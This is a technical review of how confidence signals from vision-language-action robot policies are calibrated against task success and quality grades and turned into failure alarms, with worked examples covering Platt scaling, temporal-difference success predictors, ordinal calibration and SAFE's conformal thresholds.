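Zollo and Zemel measured how well the raw token probabilities of four models predict success. They tested OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA on four suites of LIBERO tasks, and versions of OpenVLA compressed to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers on three of those suites, for a total of 22 combinations. Each combination had 500 rollouts, from ten tasks with 50 starting positions each. They defined confidence as the average probability of the selected tokens and measured it before the robot moved, because early warnings are the most useful. To calculate ECE, they sorted the rollouts into twelve groups of equal size.

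The table gives the success rate and ECE for the uncompressed models.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 83%, 0.088 | 88%, 0.060 | 76%, 0.151 | 53%, 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | 86%, 0.113 | 94%, 0.046 | 85%, 0.129 | 77%, 0.175 |
| UniVLA | 97%, 0.162 | 96%, 0.082 | 96%, 0.116 | 93%, 0.134 |
| NORA | 89%, 0.099 | 96%, 0.210 | 88%, 0.065 | 67%, 0.184 |

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration error tended to fall as success rose. UniVLA and NORA had no clear pattern, and NORA's calibration error was highest, at 0.210, on its most successful suite. Only 4% of those rollouts failed, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of that error, and NORA's confidence must have been far too low. Zollo and Zemel suggest that token design may matter. OpenVLA and MolmoAct learn to predict tokens that represent individual action dimensions, while UniVLA and NORA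 use compressed or latent codes whose probabilities are less closely related to success.

Brier scores and log loss improved with the success rate for all four models. Part of this improvement is arithmetic, since a forecaster who always states the true success rate p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at 50% success to about 0.05 at 95%. To check how much the variation in confidence between rollouts contributed, Zollo and Zemel replaced each confidence with the average for its combination of model and suite. The Brier scores generally changed little.

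Always forecasting the success rate is a tougher benchmark. OpenVLA succeeded in 82.8% of the Spatial rollouts, so a constant forecast of 82.8% would have given a Brier score of 0.142, against 0.150 for the token probabilities. The constant forecast scores better in all 22 combinations. The comparison is a little unfair, because the success rate is known only after testing, but any team that deploys a robot should have tested it first. Raw token confidence may still contain useful information on the wrong scale, which recalibration is meant to correct.

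The rule for combining token probabilities can also make calibration look better than it is. For UniVLA, using the highest token probability instead of the average cut the mean ECE from 0.123 to 0.049. But the highest of several token probabilities is usually close to 1, so this rule amounts to predicting success every time, which is nearly right for a model that succeeds in 96% of rollouts. Log loss got worse, rising from 0.276 to 0.589.

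### Confidence during the task

A robot can often collect more information before it does anything risky. Zollo and Zemel therefore also measured calibration at 100 points along each rollout, for OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on three suites. In all six settings, ECE and Brier score improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed rollouts also tended to be largest around the middle. UniVLA showed the same rise and fall in calibration.

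The late decline occurs because token probabilities describe the next movement rather than the outcome. Once a bottle has rolled out of reach, the robot will almost certainly fail, but the policy may still assign a high probability to returning the arm to rest. Averaging the confidence over all steps so far improved the Brier score throughout the task, because failed rollouts had lower averages. It generally worsened ECE, because even those lower averages were far above the true chance of success.

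The halfway point of a rollout is known only after the rollout ends, so an operator can't wait for it and read off the confidence there. Failed LIBERO rollouts run until the time limit, while successful ones stop early, so the midpoint of a failure comes later than the midpoint of a success on the same task.

Zollo and Zemel illustrate the possible benefit with a robot putting a wine bottle on a rack. In one rollout, confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, before the robot touched the bottle, and the robot later knocked the bottle over. In another, confidence started low but recovered, and the robot succeeded. In another successful rollout, however, confidence dipped during the grasp, so these cases only show that the idea is worth testing.

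### Averaging over rephrased instructions

A model's confidence can change when an instruction is reworded, for example from "pick up the coffee cup" to "grab the mug", even though the task is the same. The first remedy tries to reduce this effect by averaging confidence over many wordings. A language model (GPT-4o-mini in the study) writes 20 rephrasings of the instruction. The VLA model processes the current image once with each rephrasing, and the mean of the 20 confidences becomes the stated confidence. The robot acts only on the original instruction.

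| Model and suite | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

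ECE fell by about 40% for OpenVLA on two suites and by 24% on the third, but hardly changed for the other models. The OpenVLA result held when Zollo and Zemel used different prompts to generate the rephrasings, and more rephrasings generally helped. On the Object suite, ECE may have little room to fall further. With twelve groups of about 42 rollouts, even a perfectly calibrated robot with 88% success would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance, unless the software corrects for this.

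The Brier scores improved by only 3% to 5% for OpenVLA, so the method mostly corrects the overall level of confidence and does little to distinguish good rollouts from bad ones. Averaging confidence across rephrased instructions is also somewhat odd in principle, because most of the averaged values belong to actions that the robot doesn't take. On the Spatial suite, a rephrased instruction produced exactly the same first movement as the original in only 13% of cases. The differences were mostly small, though, averaging less than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1.

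Zollo and Zemel expect little delay if the hardware processes all the wordings of an instruction in parallel. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a confidence estimate took 713 milliseconds with rephrasing and 65 without. That delay hardly matters before the first movement, but it would be serious for a robot that has to update its confidence as it works.

### Platt scaling

The second remedy learns a correction from past rollouts. Platt scaling passes the raw confidence c through an S-shaped curve:

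g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β))

An engineer collects rollouts with known outcomes, finds the α and β that give the lowest log loss on them, and applies the curve to the confidence of new rollouts without changing the robot's actions. Suppose rollouts with a raw confidence of 0.95 succeed 80% of the time and those with 0.85 succeed 50% of the time. With α = 13.9 and β = −11.8, the curve maps 0.95 to 0.80, 0.85 to 0.50, and 0.90 to 0.67.

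A single curve assumes that all action dimensions need the same correction. Zollo and Zemel compared each dimension's token probability with task success and found that ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions, with no dimension consistently best or worst. One possible reason is that nearly every demonstration includes opening or closing the gripper, while large wrist rotations are rare. They therefore fitted a separate curve g_d for each dimension and averaged the seven results:

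confidence = (1/7) Σ_d g_d(p_d)

where p_d is the probability of the selected token in dimension d. They tested this with MolmoAct and the three versions of OpenVLA on two suites, using 100 rollouts to fit the curves and 400 to test them, and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits. The separate curves consistently had lower ECE than a single curve, by almost 20% in some cases.

Averaging the seven results is a crude way to combine them. If a robot succeeds half the time, and two independent signs each put its chance of success at 80%, the combined probability is 94%, but the average is only 80%. The action dimensions are unlikely to be independent, so the actual error from averaging is probably smaller. Still, a method that weighed the dimensions together might do better.

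Platt scaling with a single curve also can't improve a ranking, because it keeps the rollouts in the same order when α is positive. If the raw confidence is unrelated to success, the best fit is a flat curve at the average success rate. This is a problem for OpenVLA on LIBERO's long tasks, where average token entropy detected failure no better than chance. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) reports a similar result for the model's least certain token, which had an AUROC of 0.449 on 100 test rollouts.

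Godwin responded by retraining the policy to make its average token confidence at least 0.2 higher at moments from successful rollouts than at moments from failed rollouts of the same task. The AUROC of the least certain token rose to 0.733, but the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A linear predictor on top of the unchanged policy had an AUROC of 0.64, and the test was too small to show that retraining beat it. Godwin did not test calibration.

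Zollo and Zemel tested only in simulation, on models already fine-tuned on the same kinds of tasks, and none of the models was flow-based. The correction is likely to be least reliable on unfamiliar tasks. A curve fitted while OpenVLA succeeds in 83% of rollouts could keep giving probabilities near 83% after someone moves the objects and the success rate falls sharply.

### Learning the probability of eventual success

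Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a small separate network to predict whether a rollout will succeed. At each step t, the network receives the history so far, hₜ, which consists of either token probabilities or the policy's internal representations, and outputs f(hₜ), an estimate of the probability of success. The Brier score at every step is lowest when f(hₜ) equals the true probability of success given the history. Reinforcement learning researchers call this true probability the value function and have long had methods for estimating it.

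The direct method trains every prediction towards the final outcome, 1 or 0. Temporal-difference learning uses a different loss:

loss = Σ (f(hₜ) − f(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

The sum covers every step before the last step, T. Training compares only the last prediction with the outcome y, and moves each earlier prediction towards the one that follows it. A copy of the network, updated only occasionally, supplies the later predictions so that the target doesn't shift at every training step.

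Suppose 100 training rollouts reach a point where the robot holds a mug by its rim, and half of them succeed. One of the 100 gets there by an unusual route and succeeds. The direct method trains the prediction for the unusual route towards 1, based on that single rollout. Temporal-difference learning trains it towards 0.5, the success rate across all 100. The second target makes better use of scarce data, but the prediction will be too low if the unusual route led to a firmer grip that the network's inputs don't reveal.

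Training on outcomes addresses the late-task problem. Token probabilities may be high after the bottle has rolled away, but a network trained on rollouts where similar histories ended in failure can lower its estimate of success. In one successful simulated rollout, the predicted chance of failure rose when the robot got stuck while dropping a tin of soup into a basket, fell after it recovered, and rose again as it reached for a second tin. Brier scores improved as rollouts went on, whereas Zollo and Zemel found that the calibration of token confidence stalled or worsened after the midpoint. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes similar behaviour in another learned predictor, whose estimate of success rose when a robot lifted a bowl and fell when the placement became unstable.

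Some of the late improvement in simulation may simply reflect rollout length. Successful LIBERO rollouts end early, so a network that tracks elapsed time can predict that a very long rollout will probably fail. The data from physical robots avoid this problem because all rollouts of a task had the same length.

The next table gives Brier scores on tasks the network had not trained on, averaged over 21 random choices of tasks. The second column shows p(1 − p), the score from always predicting the policy's overall success rate, p. "Direct" means training towards the final outcome, and "TD" means temporal-difference learning.

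| Policy and tasks | Success rate only | Tokens, direct | Tokens, TD | Internal, direct | Internal, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO long tasks | 0.250 | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.248 | 0.344 | 0.192 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO long tasks | 0.085 | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO long tasks | 0.240 | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.163 |
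| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.288 | 0.215 |
| π0, LIBERO long tasks | 0.146 | – | – | 0.172 | 0.097 |

Temporal-difference learning had the lower score in ten of eleven comparisons. With token probabilities alone, it came close to or beat the versions with access to the policy's internals, which matters for commercial models that expose only their outputs. π0 has no usable token probabilities, but the method works on its internal representations, so it extends to flow-based models.

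Better Brier scores did not always mean better failure detection. For OpenVLA on LIBERO, the Brier score of the version with internal representations improved from 0.255 to 0.218, but its AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.65. On the WidowX arm, the best AUROC, 0.83, came from an older detector whose score is not a probability.

UniVLA, a different model from the one of the same name in Zollo and Zemel's study, succeeded in 90.6% of rollouts, and no version of the predictor did better than a constant forecast of 90.6%. The training may partly explain this. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues gave failures and successes equal total weight, which shifts the predictions towards those for a policy that succeeds half the time. The Franka data have a related problem, because the researchers who collected them deliberately recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. If the robot normally succeeded 80%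 of the time, a prediction of 50% learned from such data should be 80%.

The predictor also has to be trained for each set-up. One trained on OpenVLA in simulation had a Brier score of 0.413 on the WidowX arm, far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, and an AUROC of 0.54. Within one set-up, its estimates can improve the robot's behaviour. On three new simulated tasks, OpenVLA reached 55% success when software sampled ten actions at each step and chose the one with the highest predicted chance of success, compared with 50% when the predictor was trained by the direct method. Choosing actions this way requires a simulator to look one step ahead, so it isn't yet practical on a physical robot.

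### Calibrating a flow-based model

Huang and colleagues also avoid token probabilities, but they need failed rollouts only for the final correction. They first measure how familiar each moment is from successful demonstrations. Each moment in the demonstrations gets a random list of +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict that list from the policy's internal representation and the step number. If 100 similar moments have different lists, the best prediction is the average of those lists, which is close to zero. For a moment with no close match, the best prediction is its own list. The average squared output is therefore about 1/n for n similar moments, which gives 0.01 for the 100 similar moments and 1 for a unique one. They average this score over the rollout so far, and the final correction, Platt scaling, turns it into a probability.

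On π0.5 in simulation, this method had a Brier score of 0.068, compared with 0.094 for always stating the average success rate and 0.072 for a simple classifier trained on labelled rollouts. It also did well on versions of LIBERO with changed objects, lighting and camera positions. But the team refitted the Platt curve on labelled rollouts from each changed version, so the result doesn't show that an existing calibration stays accurate after such changes.

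The method was less convincing on a physical arm. The table compares its Brier scores over 151 rollouts with those of a baseline that always gives the task's success rate as its confidence.

| Task | Successes | Method | Success rate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

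The constant forecast has an advantage because it uses results from the same rollouts it is scored on, and the samples are small. Even so, the method did worse than always predicting a 50% chance of success on the towel task, where a good forecast would help most because the robot failed half the time.

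## Calibrating confidence against quality grades

A calibrated probability of success doesn't distinguish a clean pick-up from one in which the robot drops the can twice before succeeding. Someone whose robot handles wine glasses would rather know how likely a clean run is. That requires calibrating the robot's confidence to grades of execution quality.

No VLA study appears to have calibrated confidence against quality grades. Valle and colleagues had signals and grades for the same 908 runs, but reported only correlations and comparisons with failures. Huang and colleagues calibrated to success or failure, and Godwin also trained on those two outcomes. Liu and colleagues trained an AI judge to predict experts' scores, but it gives a finished run one score rather than a set of probabilities, and they tested it by rank correlation and average error. Methods for this kind of calibration come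 mostly from weather forecasting and medicine. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (Edlinger, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) notes that research on calibration for ordered outcomes is scarce even there.

### Probabilities for ordered outcomes

A run can end in failure or in a success of low, medium or high quality. Suppose the software gives these four outcomes probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Adding from the top gives a 60% chance of a high grade, an 80% chance of at least medium and a 90% chance of success. The forecast is calibrated to the grades if each of these cumulative statements matches its frequency:

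P(outcome is k or better | stated probability of k or better = v) = v

for every v, with k standing for low, medium or high. The statement for "low or better" is the binary calibration of success, so calibration to grades includes it and adds two further conditions.

*Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2019) introduced this condition as threshold calibration. It depends only on the order of the grades. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that coding the outcomes as 1, 2, 3, 4 or as 1, 2, 5, 20 gives the same result.

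Resin and colleagues construct a forecaster that satisfies threshold calibration and is still badly wrong. Here are their numbers, with the three outcomes treated as grades of successful runs.

| Share of runs | Stated low, medium, high | Actual low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| 20% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 20%, 70% |
| 20% | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

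The first two rows contain 80 of the 100 runs, all with a stated 25% chance of a high grade. Of these, 6 + 14 = 20 earn a high grade, so the 25% is correct on average, but the true chance is 10% in the first row and 70% in the second. A stricter condition, auto-calibration, requires the whole set of probabilities to be right for every distinct forecast. The two conditions are identical when there are only two outcomes, but with more outcomes auto-calibration is very hard to check because few runs share exactly the same forecast.

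### From a signal to probabilities

Ordinal logistic regression extends Platt scaling to several outcomes. For an uncertainty signal u, it fits

ln [P(k or better) / P(worse than k)] = α_k − βu

with a separate α for each of the three cumulative statements and a single β for all of them. The single β means that a rise in uncertainty divides the odds of every statement by the same factor, an assumption called proportional odds. If the factor is 3, a 90% chance of success (odds of 9 to 1) falls to 75% (3 to 1), and a 60% chance of a high grade (1.5 to 1) falls to 33% (0.5 to 1).

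Isotonic regression assumes only that no cumulative probability rises as uncertainty rises, and does not require an S-shaped curve. For each statement, the software sorts the runs by uncertainty and computes how often the statement was true at each level. Wherever that frequency rises with uncertainty, the software merges the neighbouring levels and uses their average. Henzi and colleagues prove that the result is the best possible fit under a broad class of scoring rules. The method has no parameters to tune.

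Take 40 invented runs, ten in each of four bands of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty | Failure | Low | Medium | High | Success | At least medium | High grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Third | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Highest | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 30% | 10% | 0% |

The success rate rises from 60% to 80% between the second and third bands, so the software merges them into 14 successes out of 20, or 70%. The other two columns fall steadily. The software therefore gives a new run in the second band a 70% chance of success, a 50% chance of at least medium quality and a 30% chance of high quality. Subtracting each figure from the one before it, starting from 100%, gives 30% for failure, 20% for low, 20% for medium and 30% for high.

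### The ranked probability score

The ranked probability score is a Brier score summed over the cumulative statements:

score = Σ_k (stated probability of k or better − o_k)²

where o_k is 1 if the run turned out k or better and 0 otherwise. It is what the continuous ranked probability score, which Henzi and colleagues use, becomes when the outcomes are coded 1 to 4. Lower is better.

For a run in the lowest band, the three stated probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If the run earns a high grade, the ranked probability score is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.21. The score is 0.41 for a medium grade, 1.01 for a low grade and 1.81 for a failure. Log loss would penalise a low grade and a failure equally, because both had a stated probability of 10%. The ranked probability score penalises the failure more, which is what an operator would want.

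The next table shows scores for four new runs. The constant forecast always uses the overall frequencies from the first 40 runs: 65% for success, 45% for at least medium quality and 25% for high.

| Uncertainty | Stated probabilities | Outcome | Score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | Medium | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Second | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | High | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Third | 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | Low | 0.26 | 0.39 |
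| Highest | 0.3, 0.1, 0 | Failure | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Average | | | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The map beats the constant forecast on these four new runs, but a real test would need far more. Those runs would also have to be new, because isotonic regression is threshold calibrated on its own training data by construction.

Like the Brier score, this score mixes calibration with discrimination. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) separates them by recalibrating the forecasts with isotonic regression and measuring how much the score improves, which is the part of the score due to poor calibration. Edlinger and colleagues also describe checking each cumulative statement by fitting a logistic curve from the stated log-odds to the observed outcomes. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme.

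### Moving a calibrator from SpatialVLA to π0

Valle and colleagues' counts for the "pick up" task show how a calibration map that works well for one robot policy could mislead an operator about another. Both policies attempted 500 scenes with the same simulated arm.

| Model | Failure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 309 | 28 | 31 | 132 |
| π0 | 339 | 84 | 26 | 51 |

SpatialVLA earned a high grade on 69% of its successes, compared with 32% for π0. A calibrator that learned SpatialVLA's rate and applied it to π0 would overstate the chance that a success earns a high grade by about 37 percentage points. The two models' success rates are much closer, at 38% for SpatialVLA and 32% for π0, so an engineer who checked only whether the calibrator's success probabilities carried over might well miss this error.

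Among π0's successes, a forecast that always gave π0's own grade frequencies would have an average ranked probability score of 0.47. Using SpatialVLA's frequencies instead would give 0.75, which is worse than the 0.50 from giving each grade a probability of one third.

A calibrator could avoid this error if its input signal gave π0's clumsier runs higher uncertainty on a scale shared by both models. Token probabilities are unlikely to do this, because SpatialVLA's tokens control the arm and π0's don't. Command unsteadiness is a better candidate because both models moved the same arm, but Valle and colleagues didn't compare its raw values between models.

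The same problem can arise between tasks. OpenVLA earned high grades for 56% of its successful pick-ups (18 of 32) but for only 10% of its successes on "move near" (7 of 69).

One repair is to keep β and re-estimate only the three values of α from new graded runs. This works if the signal separates good runs from bad ones equally well in both settings. Estimating a rate near 32% to within ten points still takes about 85 graded successes, and π0 would need about 260 attempts to produce them.

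### Few grades to learn from

Of Valle and colleagues' twelve combinations of model and task, only two, SpatialVLA and π0 on "pick up", have at least 20 runs in every grade. SpatialVLA on "put in" has only two low-quality runs, so any estimate of what a low-quality run looks like for that combination would rest on two videos.

Isotonic regression needs an especially large amount of data. In the invented example, it gave the highest uncertainty band a 0% chance of a high grade because none of ten runs earned one, but a true rate of 25% would produce that result about once in 18 tries. *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (2025) proves that the squared error of isotonic regression shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of runs. Halving the typical error in a stated probability therefore takes eight times as many graded runs, compared with four times as many for a logistic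 model whose assumptions hold.

Edlinger and colleagues compared models for ordered outcomes using simulated medical data and data from real patients, where the outcome was five degrees of coronary artery disease. When the data broke the proportional odds assumption, models that relied on it often gave poor probabilities, even with large training sets. When the assumption held, multinomial regression, which ignores the order of the outcomes, had only modest errors. They generally recommend multinomial regression, although it needs more data.

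With one signal and four outcomes, the proportional odds model has four parameters and the multinomial model has six. With ten signals, they have 13 and 33, and 33 is a lot to estimate from a few dozen graded successes. A robotics team would probably do best to choose one or two signals beforehand and use the proportional odds model until it has more grades. It could also merge the low and medium grades, but Edlinger and colleagues advise against merging categories because this loses information and the merged cases may need different responses.

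### Where failures belong

The experts in Valle and colleagues' study graded only successes. Failures are easy to add as a fourth outcome because their counts are known, but doing so assumes that a failure is always worse than a low-quality success and that the signal follows the same order.

For π0 on "pick up", the steadiness of the commands doesn't follow the order of the quality grades, since low-quality successes had less steady commands than failures in 66% of comparisons. As commands get less steady, a run may become less likely to earn a high grade without becoming much more likely to fail. Neither ordinal logistic regression with a single β nor isotonic regression can represent a success rate that falls and then rises again.

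The continuation ratio model, another of the methods that Edlinger and colleagues compare, suits these data better. It splits the forecast into stages:

P(high) = P(success) × P(at least medium, given success) × P(high, given at least medium)

For π0's pick-ups, the overall rates multiply to 0.322 × 0.478 × 0.662 = 0.102, which matches its 51 high-quality runs in 500. Each stage can have its own β, and the resulting probabilities are always consistent. The stages could also use different signals, since on this task top-token uncertainty was better at detecting failure and unsteady commands were better at separating the grades.

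Failures also differ in quality. In the collection that Navasardyan and colleagues assembled, the robot had made partial progress in 61.2% of failed runs, and in 90.7% it could still have finished without help. An operator might prefer such a failure to a success that broke something. Grading failures as well would let the calibrator learn these differences. Liu and colleagues' experts did grade failures, and their recordings include the robots' actions. Researchers could therefore compute command unsteadiness for the policy-controlled runs and attempt the calibration, although the human-operated runs would not help.

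### Experts who disagree

Suppose ten experts watch a run, and six grade it high, three medium and one low. An engineer can use a single label, in this case high, or keep the spread of 60%, 30% and 10%. A calibrated probability of "high" is the chance that the panel's verdict will be high if the engineer uses single labels, or the chance that an expert picked at random would grade the run high if the engineer keeps the spread.

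The choice also determines which forecast looks better. The table gives the ranked probability score for this run, first against the forced label and then averaged over the ten experts' grades.

| Forecast | Against the forced label | Average over ten experts |
|---|---|---|
| High, with certainty | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% high, 30% medium, 10% low | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The best evidence that this matters in practice comes from models that answer questions about images. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (Lan, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) used a dataset in which ten people answered each question and marked how sure they were. It calibrated two models with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities sharper or flatter. For BEiT3, the more accurate of the two, calibrating to accuracy widened the gap between its probabilities and the distribution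 of people's answers, while calibrating to that distribution narrowed it.

Higher accuracy did not mean a closer match to people's answers either. Before calibration, BEiT3 was 92% accurate on the questions where people were most certain and 76% accurate on those where they were least certain. But its probabilities were slightly closer to people's answers on the second group, with a distance of 0.42 compared with 0.46 on the first (0 is a perfect match).

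Questions about images can have several valid answers, so people probably disagree more when answering them than trained graders do when following a written guide. Valle and colleagues' two engineers differed on only about one video in ten, so forcing a single label on each video barely distorts most of their data. The distortion is concentrated in the borderline runs, where an operator most needs to know that opinions differ.

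Averaging has a similar drawback, since it hides disagreement between experts. Liu and colleagues store the mean of ten scores, so a run that half the experts score 4 and the other half score 8 gets the same grade as a run that everyone scores 6.

Some disagreement between reviewers comes from error. Navasardyan and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes overlooked a brief retry or bump. A calibrator trained on the full spread of grades would fit those oversights as if they were legitimate differences in judgement, so it makes sense to correct factual mistakes first and keep the differences that remain.

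### Grades for different users

A calibrated 60% chance of a high grade is correct only for the grading guide used to calibrate it. If the same robot gets a new owner who doesn't mind retries, or who can't accept a bottle left on its side, the old probabilities no longer apply.

An alternative is to calibrate the probability of each event and let users attach their own weights. Suppose the software predicts a 20% chance of a minor bump and a 30% chance of a single retry. Under Navasardyan and colleagues' standard weights, each event deducts half a point, so the expected deduction is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 points. Someone handling wine glasses might deduct two points for a retry, which would raise the expected deduction to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.70 points.

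This works for expected scores because the deductions add up. The probability of a particular grade also depends on how often the events occur together, since a run with both a bump and a retry may drop two grades. Calibrating confidence for rare events, such as breakage, would take many more rollouts than calibrating it for grades. But the event labels would stay useful for longer, because a new user could apply a new formula to the old records without rewatching the videos.

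### Forecasting a grade during the run

Experts grade a run after it ends, but an operator needs the forecast before then. A map fitted to whole-run averages can't simply be applied to a partial average. The first few seconds are usually a smooth approach to the object, so an early average would make nearly every run look high-quality.

Huang and colleagues' method for predicting success avoids this mismatch by using the average so far. Its input also includes the step number, which matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift. The step number is relative to a fixed length because a run's actual length isn't known in advance. The same design could work with grades as the target, though nobody seems to have tried it.

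A mistake during a run can also rule out a high grade without ruling out success. A robot that drops a can and picks it up again may be as likely to succeed as before, but under Valle and colleagues' guide, any drop rules out a high grade. The correct probability of "high" is then zero for the rest of the run, regardless of how the signal changes afterwards. A forecaster therefore needs to detect drops and collisions as they happen, as well as measure uncertainty.

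Recording a signal at every step also makes the dataset look larger than it is. If software records 100 steps in each of π0's 161 successful pick-ups, it produces 16,100 readings but only 161 grades. All the readings from one run share a grade, so an engineer has to assign each whole run to either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the calibrator can look accurate merely because it was trained on other readings from the runs used to test it.

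## Turning a confidence signal into an alarm

A robot that works alone needs a rule for when to stop, back up or call a person. The usual rule compares a failure score with a threshold at every step and raises an alarm the first time the score reaches it. Each step adds a small chance of a false alarm, so the threshold has to limit that chance over the whole run rather than at a single step.

### How SAFE scores a run

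*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) introduced the detector that later work most often uses for comparison. Most earlier detectors had to be trained separately for each task, which doesn't suit a robot that takes new instructions every day. SAFE learns from several tasks at once, and the team tested it on tasks left out of its training.

The detector's input is the last layer of numbers inside the VLA model, just before the model converts them into tokens or velocities. When these numbers were plotted for π0-FAST, a token-based version of π0, on LIBERO's long tasks, failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region. In one run, the numbers stayed outside that region until the robot dropped a pot. The plot for a real Franka arm showed no clean separation.

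A small network g turns the numbers at each step, eₜ, into a value between 0 and 1. The score is the running total:

sₜ = g(e₁) + g(e₂) + … + g(eₜ)

Training pushes the score towards its maximum, t, in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones:

loss = Σ over failed runs of Σₜ (t − sₜ) + Σ over successful runs of Σₜ sₜ

The only label is the outcome of the whole run, so training also raises the score for a faultless approach to an object if the robot later drops it. The score is a running total, so it can't fall when a robot fumbles and then recovers. A second version uses a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps, and its score can fall. Both versions add less than a millisecond per decision.

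### A threshold that moves with time

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set a threshold that gives a chosen error rate if new data resemble the held-out data. SAFE uses functional conformal prediction, which lets the threshold change during the run, because a running total rises even when the run is going well. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method and describes the steps.

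An engineer first chooses α, the acceptable share of successful runs that set off an alarm, and splits a set of held-out successful runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score μₜ at each step and a width wₜ, which is the largest distance from the average once the most extreme runs are left out. For each run in the second group, the software finds the largest excess:

D = maximum over t of (sₜ − μₜ)/wₜ

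It then chooses h so that roughly a fraction 1 − α of these runs stay below the threshold μₜ + h × wₜ.

Suppose the second group has nine runs, with D values of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.4, and α is 20%. With the usual correction for small samples, h is the eighth-smallest value, 1.6, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. Early in the run, the average score is 0.05 and the width is 0.03, so the threshold is about 0.10. Later, the average is 0.20 and the width is 0.10, so the threshold is 0.36.

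A tenth successful run from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It sets off an alarm only in ninth or tenth place, so the chance of a false alarm is 20%. This is true however good or bad the detector is.

### What the threshold guarantees

On average over repeated calibrations, at most a fraction α of successful runs will set off an alarm. This guarantee holds if new successful runs come from the same mix of tasks and conditions as the calibration runs.

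This guarantee doesn't mean that the alarm will catch failures. A detector that produced random scores would satisfy it, and at α = 20% would catch about 20% of failures.

Gu and colleagues write that an alarm declares a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α", which is easy to misread as the chance that the alarm is right. That chance also depends on how often the robot fails and how many of the failures the detector catches. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and its detector catches 80% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. The detector raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are right.

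The bound also holds only on average across the mix of tasks. If ten tasks are equally common among successful runs and α is 10%, the bound would still hold if every successful run of one task set off an alarm and successful runs of the other nine never did. An owner who mostly uses the robot for that task would soon switch the alarm off.

The guarantee does not cover new tasks. Gu and colleagues calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones in five set-ups. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the target in two set-ups and exceeded it in the other three.

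### Familiar tasks, new tasks and altered scenes

The table gives the AUROC for detecting failure. The simulated tests used LIBERO's long tasks and SimplerEnv, and the tests on a real arm used 13 tasks. In LIBERO, the team cut all runs of a task to the same length so that a detector couldn't use a run's duration to identify failures.

| Signal | Simulated, familiar | Simulated, new | Real arm, familiar | Real arm, new |
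|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running total | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SAFE, recurrent | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Distance to stored runs | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average token probability | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The simulation results for token probability cover only the two models that produce tokens. SAFE was the best method overall, but on the real arm its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.64 on new tasks, where a robot is most likely to need help.

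The scene or instructions for a familiar task can also change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects and clutter, reworded the instructions, and ran the unchanged policy again. They used these runs to train a SAFE-style detector and set its threshold, then tested it under further changes, including new objects and different lighting on the real arm.

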